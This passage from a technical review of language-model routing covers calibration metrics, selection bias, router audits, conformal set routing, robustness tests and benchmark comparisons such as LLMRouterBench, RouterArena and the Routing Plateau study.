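The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of queries. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. Real predictors rarely give the same value twice, so engineers group the estimates into ranges, and the result depends somewhat on where they draw the boundaries.

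The Brier score is the average of (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the estimate and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimate of 0.90 adds 0.01 if the model is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a group of queries with the same estimate p̂, of which the model gets a share f right, the average is

(p̂ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect estimate for the group.

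A predictor can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. Model A is right on 69% of all the queries in the table, so a predictor that always predicted 0.69 would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between queries. Its Brier score would be 0.214, slightly worse than the miscalibrated predictor's 0.210.

### When errors change the choice

If all calls cost the same, only the order of the estimates matters. Suppose A and B have true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, and the predictor gives 0.60 and 0.55. The router still correctly picks A. But if A's price term is 0.08 higher than B's, the router wrongly picks B, because the estimated difference is only 0.05, while the true difference of 0.10 justifies A's extra cost.

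An error that raises every model's estimate by the same amount doesn't affect the choice of model, because the routing rule only compares the estimates. But it would make warnings that no model is likely to answer well less reliable.

As in the locality argument, if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the chosen model is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This holds whatever causes the errors. Let u_m be the true value of p_m(x) − λ·c_m and û_m its estimate. If the router picks model a and the best model is b, then

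u_a ≥ û_a − ε ≥ û_b − ε ≥ u_b − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the router picked the model with the highest estimate. The bound cannot be tightened. If ε is 0.05 and two models have true values of 0.80 and 0.70, both estimates could be 0.75, and the router could pick the worse model and lose the full 0.10.

This guarantee requires accurate estimates for each query, which calibration alone does not ensure. In the earlier region that mixed easy and hard queries, an estimate of 0.575 for the cheap model is perfectly calibrated because it equals the model's average accuracy there, but it is off by 0.375 on every query.

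Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *R2V Agent*, prove a version of the guarantee for average errors. Their router decides at each step of an agent's task whether to continue with a small model or call a large one. If the large model costs 2 cents more and a failure costs 10 cents, the best rule is to call the large model when the small model's risk of failure exceeds 0.2. Using estimated risks instead of the true ones adds at most the cost of a failure times the average size of the error, so an average error of 0.05 adds at most half a cent per step. The calculation assumes that calling the large model always prevents the failure.

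### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten models all have a true probability of 0.70 on a query, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is right on average, but the router picks the highest one. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 0.70 + 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.78. The average would be 0.73 with two models and 0.83 with a hundred.

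The router loses no accuracy here, because all ten models are equally good, but an operator who expects 78% right answers will get 70%. The bias can also waste money when prices differ. If one model is cheaper than the other nine, and the saving is worth a 0.05 drop in the probability of a right answer, every query should go to that model. But on about two thirds of queries, the highest of the other nine estimates exceeds the cheaper model's by more than 0.05, so the router overpays.

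The bias is smaller when the predictor's errors are shared across models. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all ten models, for instance because the predictor misjudges how hard the query is, the excess halves to about four points.

Recalibration can also help. In this example, a model with an estimate of 0.78 is right only 70% of the time, so correcting each model's estimates would bring them all back to 0.70. But calibrating each model separately does not always remove the bias. A model's estimate can be the highest because the other models' estimates are low, which may mean that the query is harder than the chosen model's estimate suggests. Engineers should therefore also check calibration on the queries that the router would send to each model.

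### Auditing the cheapest router that meets a target

The same bias affects the choice between whole routers. Suppose an operator wants at most 30% wrong answers and uses 400 queries to test a router whose true error rate is 32%. The router has about a one in five chance of appearing to meet the target. If the operator tests ten such routers, each on its own 400 queries, the chance that at least one appears to meet it is nearly nine in ten.

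In November 2026, Hu, Zhan and colleagues measured this effect in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*. Their routers could decline to answer a query, so each target, or contract, included both a maximum error rate on answered queries (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of queries to answer (40% or 60%). For each of 19 groups of RouterBench tasks, they built candidate routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen one on the remaining 60%. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

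| Rule for choosing a router | Found a router to deploy | Deployed router missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that meets the target in the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Cheapest on separate data, then audited | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Fixed margin of 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Fixed margin of 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |

The second rule picks one router before the audit, so a router cannot be chosen because it got lucky in the audit. The rule still failed in 21% of deployments, because minimising cost tends to select routers that barely meet the target and can easily fall short on new data. Most misses were small, with a median of 1.9 points and an average of 3.2. Some may reflect chance variation in the test data, since a router exactly at the limit would fail about half the time.

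Hu and colleagues propose MARC-P, which resamples the audit queries 1,000 times to get a pessimistic estimate of each router's error rate and coverage. A router qualifies only if these estimates beat the target by at least five points. Among the qualifying routers that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest, MARC-P picks the one with the largest margin. If none qualifies, it deploys nothing. The fixed-margin rules choose in much the same way but use the audit results without resampling.

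MARC-P's reliability costs money. When the aim was to minimise average cost, the routers it chose cost more than twice as much per query as the cheapest ones that passed the audit, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of decisions. A fixed margin of 10 points was almost as reliable as MARC-P, and the study found no clear difference in cost between them. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit by setting a stricter target in the audit than in the contract.

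The problem also appeared with learned routers. Hu and colleagues tested 48 versions of a nearest-neighbour router modelled on CARROT, using ten datasets and 11 language models. The cheapest version that passed the audit missed its target in 334 of 983 deployments, compared with 31 of 828 for MARC-P. The researchers drew the audit and test queries at random from the same datasets, which favours every rule because live traffic changes over time.

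### Recalibrating on held-out data

An engineer can correct a predictor without retraining it by learning how its estimates relate to the observed results on a set of held-out queries. For the three-estimate predictor above, the simplest correction replaces 0.90 with 0.80, 0.70 with 0.65 and 0.50 with 0.55. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T before applying the sigmoid. With T = 1.6, an estimate of 0.90 becomes 0.80 and 0.70 becomes 0.63, while 0.50 does not change. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which is more flexible but needs more data.

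If the engineer corrects every model's estimates with the same increasing function, their order stays the same, so the router picks the same model when prices are equal. Using a different function for each model can change which one it picks. Either way, two queries with the same estimate for a model will still have the same estimate after correction.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the records of eight language models. Given a question and a model's name, this single predictor outputs the probability that the model answers correctly. They usually also gave it the model's answer, which a router does not have, but they tested a version without it. The table shows how well these predictors forecast Llama 3.1 8B's results on MMLU.

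| What the predictor reads | Forecasts that were right | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 72.0% | 0.781 | 0.024 |
| Question and chosen option | 78.9% | 0.852 | 0.034 |
| Question and full answer | 82.0% | 0.890 | 0.023 |

The probabilities were about as well calibrated without the answer as with it, so good calibration is possible before any model has answered. Without the answer, however, they were much worse at separating questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A predictor trained only on Llama 3.1 8B's own records did slightly worse from the question alone, with an AUC of 0.735 and an ECE of 0.030, so records from other models helped.

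Models were also no better at predicting their own results than other models were. From the question alone, Llama 3 70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. One network can therefore estimate probabilities for a pool of models, although an 8-billion-parameter predictor that also reads the answer takes about an eighth of a second for each question and model.

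The benefit of recalibration depends on how far off the estimates are. Xiao and colleagues found that isotonic regression reduced a badly trained predictor's ECE from 0.146 to 0.034. On predictors that were already well calibrated, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE by only 0.3 points, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.5 points and Platt scaling by 1.3.

### Returning a set of models

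*RACER*, from March 2026, deals with unreliable estimates by letting the router return several models when its confidence is low. The operator chooses an acceptable miss rate, such as 10%, and the method makes each set just large enough that at least 90% of sets include a model that answers correctly. The system then calls every model in the set and combines their answers by voting.

The method needs a calibration set of n queries with known results for every model. Each model's score on a query is 1 minus the router's estimate for it, so a low score means high confidence. For each calibration query, RACER records the lowest score among the models that answered correctly. It then finds the smallest threshold t for which

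(number of recorded scores above t, plus 1) / (n + 1)

is no more than the acceptable miss rate. With 99 calibration queries and a miss rate of 10%, up to 9 recorded scores can be above the threshold. A new query goes to every model with a score of t or less. If t is 0.45 and the router's estimates are 0.70, 0.58 and 0.40, the scores are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.60, and the set contains the first two models.

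The guarantee assumes that the calibration queries and the new query are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds, for example, if all are random draws from the same traffic. The new query's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 recorded scores, so it has about a 10% chance of being among the ten highest. The guarantee holds even if the router's estimates are uncalibrated or poor, though poor estimates lead to larger sets.

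However, the guarantee holds only on average across queries, so a 10% miss rate could mean 5% on the easy nine tenths of queries and 55% on the hard tenth. To handle queries that no model can answer, RACER also adds a "none of them" option and counts the set as correct if it includes that option. If the set also contains real models, the system still gives an answer, which is wrong. Voting can also reject the right answer when most of the chosen models are wrong.

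In tests with seven small open models and four benchmarks, the measured miss rate over 100 random splits stayed close to the 10% target. The researchers also tuned the miss rate and the voting method for accuracy.

| Base router | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with RACER |
|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| Small neural network | 57.0% | 60.6% |

The paper emphasises the five-point gain over the best single model, which scored 57.1%, but RouterDC alone accounts for 3.8 of those points. The largest gain over a base router, 3.6 points, was over the neural network, whose accuracy matched that of one candidate, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, on all four benchmarks. That router had probably sent every query to MetaMath-Mistral-7B, so it was easy to improve.

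RACER made up to 58.6% fewer calls than a system that calls all seven models, but even then it averaged about 2.9 calls per query, whereas an ordinary router makes one.

### Unfamiliar queries

Corrections based on past queries become unreliable when the traffic changes. In the RACER example with miss rates of 5% on easy queries and 55% on hard ones, if hard queries go from one in ten to four in ten, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 25%. The threshold stays the same, and the operator gets no warning.

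How much accuracy a router loses on new queries depends on how much they differ from its training queries. *LLM Router* trained its activation-based router on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on the humanities and social sciences. Accuracy was only 0.74 points lower than that of a router that had seen similar questions. When the researchers left Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, out of the training data, accuracy on it fell by 11.43 points. The router's AUC on these questions was 0.64, and routers based on text embeddings reached at most 0.55, close to guessing. RouteLLM's routers, trained only on votes, did about as well as chance on exam questions.

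A predictor applied to a new dataset sometimes ranks answers well but gives poorly calibrated probabilities. Xiao and colleagues applied a predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The predictor reads both the questions and the models' answers. Its AUC was 0.896, the same as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, around 700 examples, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

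An operator facing new traffic can grade the models' answers to a small sample of queries and check both calibration and AUC. If the AUC is still high, recalibration may be enough. If it is close to 0.5, the predictor barely distinguishes the queries a model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong, and it needs new training data or better features.

### Judging a query by its category

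Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested whether routers respond to a query's difficulty or only to its type. Their DSC benchmark ("diverse, simple, and categorized") includes many easy tasks that a weak model should answer as well as a strong one, such as arithmetic with a single operation. They tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock. The table gives the share of queries that each router sent to its stronger model, from their 2025 preprint.

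| Router | Simple programs | Simple arithmetic | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 94% | 45% |
| Llama 3 classifier | 92% | 100% | 98% | 55% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 32% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 30% | 64% | 80% | 70% |

The RouteLLM routers sent nearly all the easy programming, arithmetic and translation tasks to GPT-4o, but only 20% to 55% of the writing tasks. The commercial routers sent fewer of the easy programming tasks to the stronger model, but still sent it most of the easy arithmetic.

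These shares depend on the threshold, which the researchers left at its default for RouteLLM. In a separate test, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the share of mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o from 100% to zero, but also moved queries in other categories to the weak model. No single threshold can send easy arithmetic to the weak model and difficult writing to the strong one if the router estimates a greater need for the strong model on the arithmetic.

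The clearest evidence comes from Kassem and colleagues, who added words related to mathematics or programming to queries about writing, role-play and science that a router had sent to the weak model. On average, the router then sent 98% of them to the strong model. A router that behaves this way overpays on easy queries in some categories, and users can influence its choice with a few irrelevant words.

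Most of the routers also sent most harmful requests to the weaker model, which was less likely to refuse them. Training a router only to predict answer quality does not take into account how safely each model handles such requests. An operator can address this separately by screening requests before routing or allowing only models with adequate safeguards into the pool.

### Stability when a query is reworded

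A user who fixes a typo or rephrases a question would normally expect it to go to the same model. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) measures how often it does. A language model rewrote each query in five ways: with typos, with synonyms, with a different sentence structure, as a full paraphrase, and with irrelevant text added. The stability score is the share of rewrites that go to the same model as the original. A router that always picks the same model scores 1, and one that picks randomly among N models scores 1/N.

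One study compared nearest-neighbour routers, using 1, 3 or 10 neighbours, with a "prompted" router, a language model that reads a list of the candidates and some example queries and then picks one candidate. With RouterBench's 11 models, the prompted router sent 59% to 62% of rewritten queries to the same model as the original, across all five kinds of rewrite, compared with 9% for random choice. None of the routers became consistently less stable as the rewrites departed further from the original, and a few typos changed the choice about as often as a full paraphrase did.

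Nearest-neighbour routing did worst with artificial pools of specialists, each of which answered every question in its own field correctly and every other question wrongly. It was accurate on the original queries, but its accuracy on the rewrites fell almost to chance. The prompted router lost less than five points in the pool of subject specialists. Huot and colleagues acknowledge that real models' abilities are less sharply divided, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Estimates based on at most 10 neighbours are also noisy.

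If two models have nearly equal probabilities on a query, a tiny change in the embedding can make the router switch models with almost no loss in expected performance. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues reworded queries for real models, their routers' accuracy fell by less than one point on average.

The stability score also assumes that rewording never changes which model is best. Lai, Hu and colleagues found that rewording often affects the models' own scores, and some rewrites change the question itself. One published example turns a question about the pain of a sore throat into one about "the pain of a sore". An operator can get a more useful measure by grading the answers to reworded queries and checking how much accuracy the router loses.

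## How routers are scored and how well they do

The most basic score for a router is its routing accuracy, the share of test queries that it sends to a model that answers them correctly:

(1/N) · Σ y_r(x)(x), summed over the N test queries x,

where r(x) is the model that the router picks and y_m(x) is 1 if model m answered x correctly. With graded scores, the same formula gives average quality.

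A router's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because it depends heavily on which models are in the pool. Researchers therefore compare it with the accuracy of the best single model and of an oracle, which always picks the best model for each query. If the best single model scores 70%, the router 73% and the oracle 90%, the router has gained 3 of the 20 available points, or 15%.

These figures depend on how researchers average the results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the percentage gain on each dataset and then averages across datasets, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain, while a rise from 80% to 85% counts as about 6%.

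The comparison with the best single model also depends on how that model is chosen. Choosing it by its results on the test queries gives it a small advantage over the router, which has to choose without seeing those results. When the top models are close, the scoring rule can determine which one is best. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 294 questions, and five different models came first depending on the scoring rule and the language.

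### The quality-cost curve

When calls differ in price, a router's accuracy depends on λ, or on the threshold for calling an expensive model. Plotting quality against average cost at every setting gives the quality-cost curve. With only two models, the share of queries sent to the large one can replace cost. Choosing between the two at random gives a straight line, so a useful router's curve must lie above that line.

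| Share sent to the large model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Router A | 60% | 72% | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| Router B | 60% | 69% | 78% | 80% | 74% |

In this made-up example, the two routers' curves have the same average height, or area under the curve. But an operator who can afford to send a quarter of the queries to the large model should choose A, and one who can afford to send half should choose B.

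Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, object to scoring a router at a single threshold or by a single area under its performance curve. They report separate figures for tight budgets, for high accuracy and for the range between. They also use AUC, which doesn't depend on how good the large model is, to measure how well a router predicts the small model's failures.

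A large difference in AUC can make only a small difference to answer quality. In one comparison, a router that used the small model's internal activations had an average AUC of 0.687, while one that used text embeddings had 0.595. On tight budgets, the first reached an average quality of 78.0% and the second 75.8%. A router with a high AUC can also waste money by sending the large model queries that both models fail, because it predicts only whether the small model will fail, not whether the large one will succeed.

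For larger pools, Li and colleagues summarise the curve by its highest accuracy relative to the best single model, and by the saving at the cheapest setting that matches that model's accuracy. The saving can depend on a tiny difference in accuracy, as EquiRouter's results showed.

### Why the oracle may be out of reach

Suppose two models each answer every query correctly half the time, at random and independently of each other. Both fail on a quarter of the queries, so the oracle scores 75%. But a router has to choose before either model answers, and either choice has a 50% chance of being right, so no router can beat 50%. The 25-point gap is due to luck. With ten such models, the oracle would score 99.9% and routers would still score 50%.

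In real pools, only some of the differences between models are predictable. Suppose half of the queries are about mathematics and half about law, and the models' errors are independent within each subject.

| | Mathematics | Law | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Best router that knows only the subject | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Oracle | 90% | 76% | 83% |

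The oracle beats the best single model by 23 points, but a router given only the query's subject can gain at most 10. If it gained all 10, it would still seem to have recovered less than half of the available gain.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three quantities that researchers often confuse. They are the oracle's gain over the best single model (23 points in the example), the largest gain possible from the information the router receives (10 points), and the gain that a particular trained router achieves on new queries, which can be negative. If Z is the information the router receives, the best possible accuracy is

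the average over queries of max P(Y_m = 1 given Z), with the maximum taken over the models m.

Shihab and colleagues prove that this equals the oracle's accuracy only if, within each group of queries that the router cannot distinguish, one model is right whenever any model is right. The mathematics queries don't meet this condition, because B is sometimes right when A is wrong.

Even if a trained router gains nothing, a better one might still find useful information in the same queries. Researchers can bound the largest possible gain when Z takes only a few values, such as task labels, but in general they cannot measure it for the full text of a query.

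Shihab and colleagues tested eight open models with up to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, each with 200 or 300 questions. The best router was a fine-tuned encoder that separately estimated each model's probability of answering correctly.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Share of the oracle's gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
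| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

The router gained only four questions on ARC-Challenge and three on GSM8K. The researchers computed confidence intervals that account for picking the best model and the best router from the same results. The intervals for the gain from routing start at zero and end between 12 and 21 points, depending on the benchmark. The study therefore can't confirm that routing helped or rule out a substantial gain.

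Multiple-choice questions make the oracle look especially strong. If eight models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 90% of the time, which is close to the oracle's score on MMLU and HellaSwag. A pool can therefore have a very strong oracle without any specialists, although the models in the study do much better than guessing. In LLMRouterBench, 20 small models answer GPQA's four-option science questions. The best scores 59% and the oracle 97%, while 20 independent guessers would give an oracle score of 99.7%.

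A fairer oracle picks the best model for each query using one set of answers, then scores that model on another set. With the two coin-flipping models, this gives the correct 50%. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) used this method on five copies of a model that reads images and text, trained identically except for the random seed. Each copy answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times. A problem counted as covered if a copy's success rate on it was at least 10%.

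An oracle that picks the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 points more of the problems than the best single copy. When the researchers shuffled each problem's answers among the copies, which removes any real difference between the copies, the oracle's advantage still averaged 9.6 points. When they picked the copy for each problem using eight answers and scored it on the other eight, the advantage was only 2.0 points. Routers produced no detectable gain. In a control where a visible feature of the problem determined which copy was the specialist, a router recovered 7.9 of the 14.6 available points. The shuffling test can miss modest differences, since it detected simulated gaps of about five points only half the time.

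*VidRouteBench* (2026) applies a similar check to systems that generate video. Picking the best system using one random seed and scoring it on another preserved 47% of the oracle's advantage. In the same analysis, twelve closed language models showed almost no predictable specialisation.

### LLMRouterBench

LLMRouterBench, released in January 2026, contains results for 33 models on 21 datasets, divided into two overlapping sets of tests. The first uses 20 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 15 datasets, and scores routers only on accuracy. The second uses 13 flagship models and 10 datasets, and also takes cost into account. The routers learn from 70% of the queries, and the scores are averages over five random splits.

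| Small models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.64% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% |
| Avengers | 71.94% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Random choice | 48.79% |

The four leading routers scored within 1.7 points of one another, although they differ greatly in complexity. MODEL-SAT trains about 14 billion parameters, while Avengers, which scored slightly higher, trains no neural network. Like UniRoute, Avengers chooses a model based on how well each one did on queries in the same cluster as the new query.

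None of the four routers did as well as using the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from routing may come from recognising broad subjects such as mathematics or code. The routers had the most trouble with queries that few models could answer. On the 410 test queries that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers picked a correct model 24.6% of the time and EmbedLLM 23.2%. Random choice would succeed at most 15% of the time.

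The choice of embedding model made little difference to most routers. When Li and colleagues replaced an encoder of 7 billion parameters with MiniLM, which has 23 million, accuracy fell by 0.3 points for EmbedLLM, 0.9 for Avengers and 2.2 for GraphRouter. These drops are small compared with the gap to the oracle, but GraphRouter's drop erased its lead over the best single model.

Adding models to the pool also raised the oracle's score by smaller and smaller amounts. A small pool of the models with the highest average accuracy had a higher oracle score than a larger pool chosen at random.

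The table below gives results for the flagship models, with the total cost of answering the test queries.

| Flagship models | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 85.66% | $23 |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.16% | $126 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.58% | $133 |
| GraphRouter, quality first | 67.79% | $150 |
| RouteLLM | 67.67% | $111 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.21% | $87 |
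| GPT-5 alone | 65.96% | $126 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.71% | $59 |
| HybridLLM | 57.56% | $19 |
| OpenRouter | 49.67% | $82 |

Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that also weighs price, beat GPT-5 by 2.6 points. At its best setting for saving money, it matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less. RouteLLM, HybridLLM and the cascade FrugalGPT chose only between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B.

Most of Avengers-Pro's gain in accuracy came from SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks. In this test, GPT-5 solved 16.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%. The router used models other than GPT-5 for these tasks and solved 35.2%, which alone adds 1.9 points to its ten-dataset average compared with GPT-5. It scored slightly below GPT-5 on seven of the ten datasets.

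OpenRouter's automatic router, the only commercial one in the comparison, scored 24.7% below GPT-5 in relative terms. It also scored lower than a random choice among the benchmark's flagship models, which averaged 53.45%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Li and colleagues could not change OpenRouter's pool, which included several older and weaker models. However, the pool also included GPT-5, so sending every query to GPT-5 would have done much better. OpenRouter also has no score on one dataset, which tests tool use, but leaving that dataset out lowers GPT-5's average only to 65.6%. The pool dates from December 2025, and the service may have changed since.

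### RouterArena and commercial routers

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests complete routing systems, including commercial ones, on about 8,400 queries in 44 subject categories. It measures accuracy, cost, added delay, how often a router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly, and how often the router picks the same model after a query is reworded.

The main leaderboard combines accuracy A with a cost score C:

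score = 1.1·A·C / (0.1·A + C).

C falls by the same amount each time a router's cost doubles, from 1 at $0.0044 per thousand queries to 0 at $200. A router with 70% accuracy that costs $1 per thousand queries scores 67.4 out of 100. At $10, it would need 78.6% accuracy for the same score.

| Router | Score |
|---|---|
| MIRT-BERT, a version of IRT-Router | 67.3 |
| Microsoft Azure (commercial) | 66.4 |
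| CARROT | 63.9 |
| vLLM-SR | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 62.7 |
| NIRT-BERT, another version of IRT-Router | 60.8 |
| GraphRouter | 60.5 |
| Not Diamond (commercial) | 59.4 |
| RouteLLM | 58.0 |
| Small neural network | 57.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.8 |
| RouterDC | 35.2 |

In the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Microsoft's router came second and Not Diamond's finished behind several free academic routers. GPT-5's built-in router did well on accuracy, but it could choose only OpenAI models, and its high costs lowered its score.

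The leaderboard is useful for choosing a product but not for comparing routing methods, because the routers choose from different pools of models. A router with good, cheap models can beat a better router whose models are bad or expensive. When every method has the same pool, the ranking changes a lot, with IRT-based routers near the bottom and nearest neighbours near the top, as the next study shows.

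### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu et al., June 2026) compares 21 methods on five benchmarks, using the same queries and pool of models for every method within a benchmark. It averages each method's results over up to six encoders. One of the benchmarks, the team's own Nine-by-30k, contains nine models' answers to about 31,000 queries.

| Benchmark | Models | Best method's accuracy | Spread of the top five methods (points) | Best method's gap to the oracle (points) |
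|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 0.52 | 30.5 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 0.21 | 11.1 |

The top five methods differ by an average of 0.22 points, and none of the differences that the researchers could test was statistically significant. Zooter, from 2023, has the highest average over the five benchmarks, just ahead of nearest neighbours. Even the best combinations of method and encoder are 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The gap shrinks to between 2.8 and 5.7 points on queries that at least half of the models answer correctly.

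Most of the routers tested on RouterBench score almost the same because they nearly always choose the best single model, so their similar scores do not necessarily mean that they have reached a common limit of skill. Several methods scored exactly 80.27% with different encoders, which suggests that they sent every query to GPT-4. The best method scored 80.39%, only 0.12 points higher. On Nine-by-30k, the repeated score is 67.34%, about one point below the best method's.

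Lu and colleagues traced much of the gap to hard queries, which they define as queries that at most three models answer correctly (at most 33 for EmbedLLM, which has a much larger pool of models). Hard queries make up 8.5% to 43.2% of queries, depending on the benchmark, but account for 53% to 81% of the gap. Routers picked a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on hard queries as on easy ones.

Routers fail on hard queries partly because these are defined as queries that few models answer correctly. Choosing at random among RouterBench's 11 models would fail on at least 73% of hard queries, while the nearest-neighbour router failed on 52%.

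The routers also have similar scores despite often disagreeing. In pairwise comparisons of 12 routers, the two routers chose different models on 1% to 70% of queries. Usually both choices were right or both were wrong, so the disagreement made no difference. When only one choice was right, the two routers were right almost equally often. In a typical pair on R2-Bench, only one router chose correctly on about 162 of every 1,000 queries where they disagreed. One router might be right on 86 of those and the other on 76, a net difference of 10.

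### More data, larger encoders and fine-tuning

The plateau might reflect too little training. To test this, Lu and colleagues built Nine-by-300k, which has the same nine models and test queries but increases the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371. They trained eight routers on both sets, with a smaller or larger version of the ModernBERT encoder, either frozen or fine-tuned.

| Training | Average accuracy | Change (points) |
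|---|---|---|
| Small training set, smaller encoder, frozen | 68.14% | – |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | +0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | +0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | +0.47 |
| Larger encoder and fine-tuning | 68.51% | +0.37 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | +1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | +1.24 |

Combining more data with fine-tuning produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense because fine-tuning adjusts the whole encoder, which takes many examples to do reliably. Using a larger encoder added almost nothing. With all three changes, every router improved, by 0.31 to 2.13 points.

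The eight routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average. A nearest-neighbour router with the larger training set and encoder, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.38%. On SPROUT and EmbedLLM, which have no larger training sets, a bigger encoder and fine-tuning raised the average by 0.50 and 1.64 points. The best fine-tuned routers on these two datasets beat nearest neighbours by less than 0.2 points.

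The 1.24-point improvement closes only about 9% of the gap to the oracle, but an unknown part of that gap is out of reach for any router. If the best single model scores 67.34%, as the recurring score suggests, the improvement raised the routers' average lead over it from 0.8 points to 2.0, a gain that an operator can get in practice.

### Competing explanations for the gap

Lu and colleagues argue that routers mainly learn which models are strong on average and fail to learn which will succeed on a particular query. Their main evidence is that routers choose models in nearly the same proportions on hard queries as on all queries. The routers pick the strongest model most of the time, while the correct answers to hard queries are spread more evenly across the models in the pool.

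The best possible router can produce the same pattern. Suppose models A, B and C have a 70%, 60% and 50% chance of answering any query correctly, independently of one another. No router can beat the 70% accuracy of always choosing A, while the oracle scores 94%. Exactly one model is right on 29% of the queries, and that model is A in 48% of those cases, B in 31% and C in 21%. These queries account for 63% of the gap to the oracle, much like the hard queries in the study. Relying on average strength would be a failure only if something in the queries predicted when B or C would do better.

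Other evidence suggests that routers gain mostly from broad patterns. In Lee's test, routing could improve the result on 29 of the 294 questions, where the best single model failed and another model was right in two separate runs. Assigning one model to each of seven task types got 21 of these 29 right. However, Lee chose the assignments using the same questions, so some of those successes may be luck. Researchers still disagree about why routers don't gain much beyond these patterns.

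One possibility is that the labels are noisy. Lee ran all 14 models twice with identical settings that should remove most randomness, and 5.4% of the scores still changed. Lai, Hu and colleagues found much more variation when they sampled answers repeatedly.

To check whether noise in single answers explains the gap between the oracle and the best router, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model on the Nine-by-30k test queries and counted a model as right if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. About 93% of its lead over the best router's original score of 68.4% remained, and they conclude that this noise is not the main cause of the gap.

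This test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't rescore the router with the new labels. Majority voting also raises the router's score when it picks a model that is right more often than not. In the example with A, B and C, the oracle would score about 97% on majority labels, so the gap to A's original 70% would grow, even though the gap is entirely due to chance. If A were also scored on the majority labels, it would get 85%, and the gap would halve to 12 points. Picking the winner from five answers and scoring it on the other five would be a better test. Real models may be more consistent than those in the example, in which case much of the gap would be repeatable, as Lu and colleagues believe.

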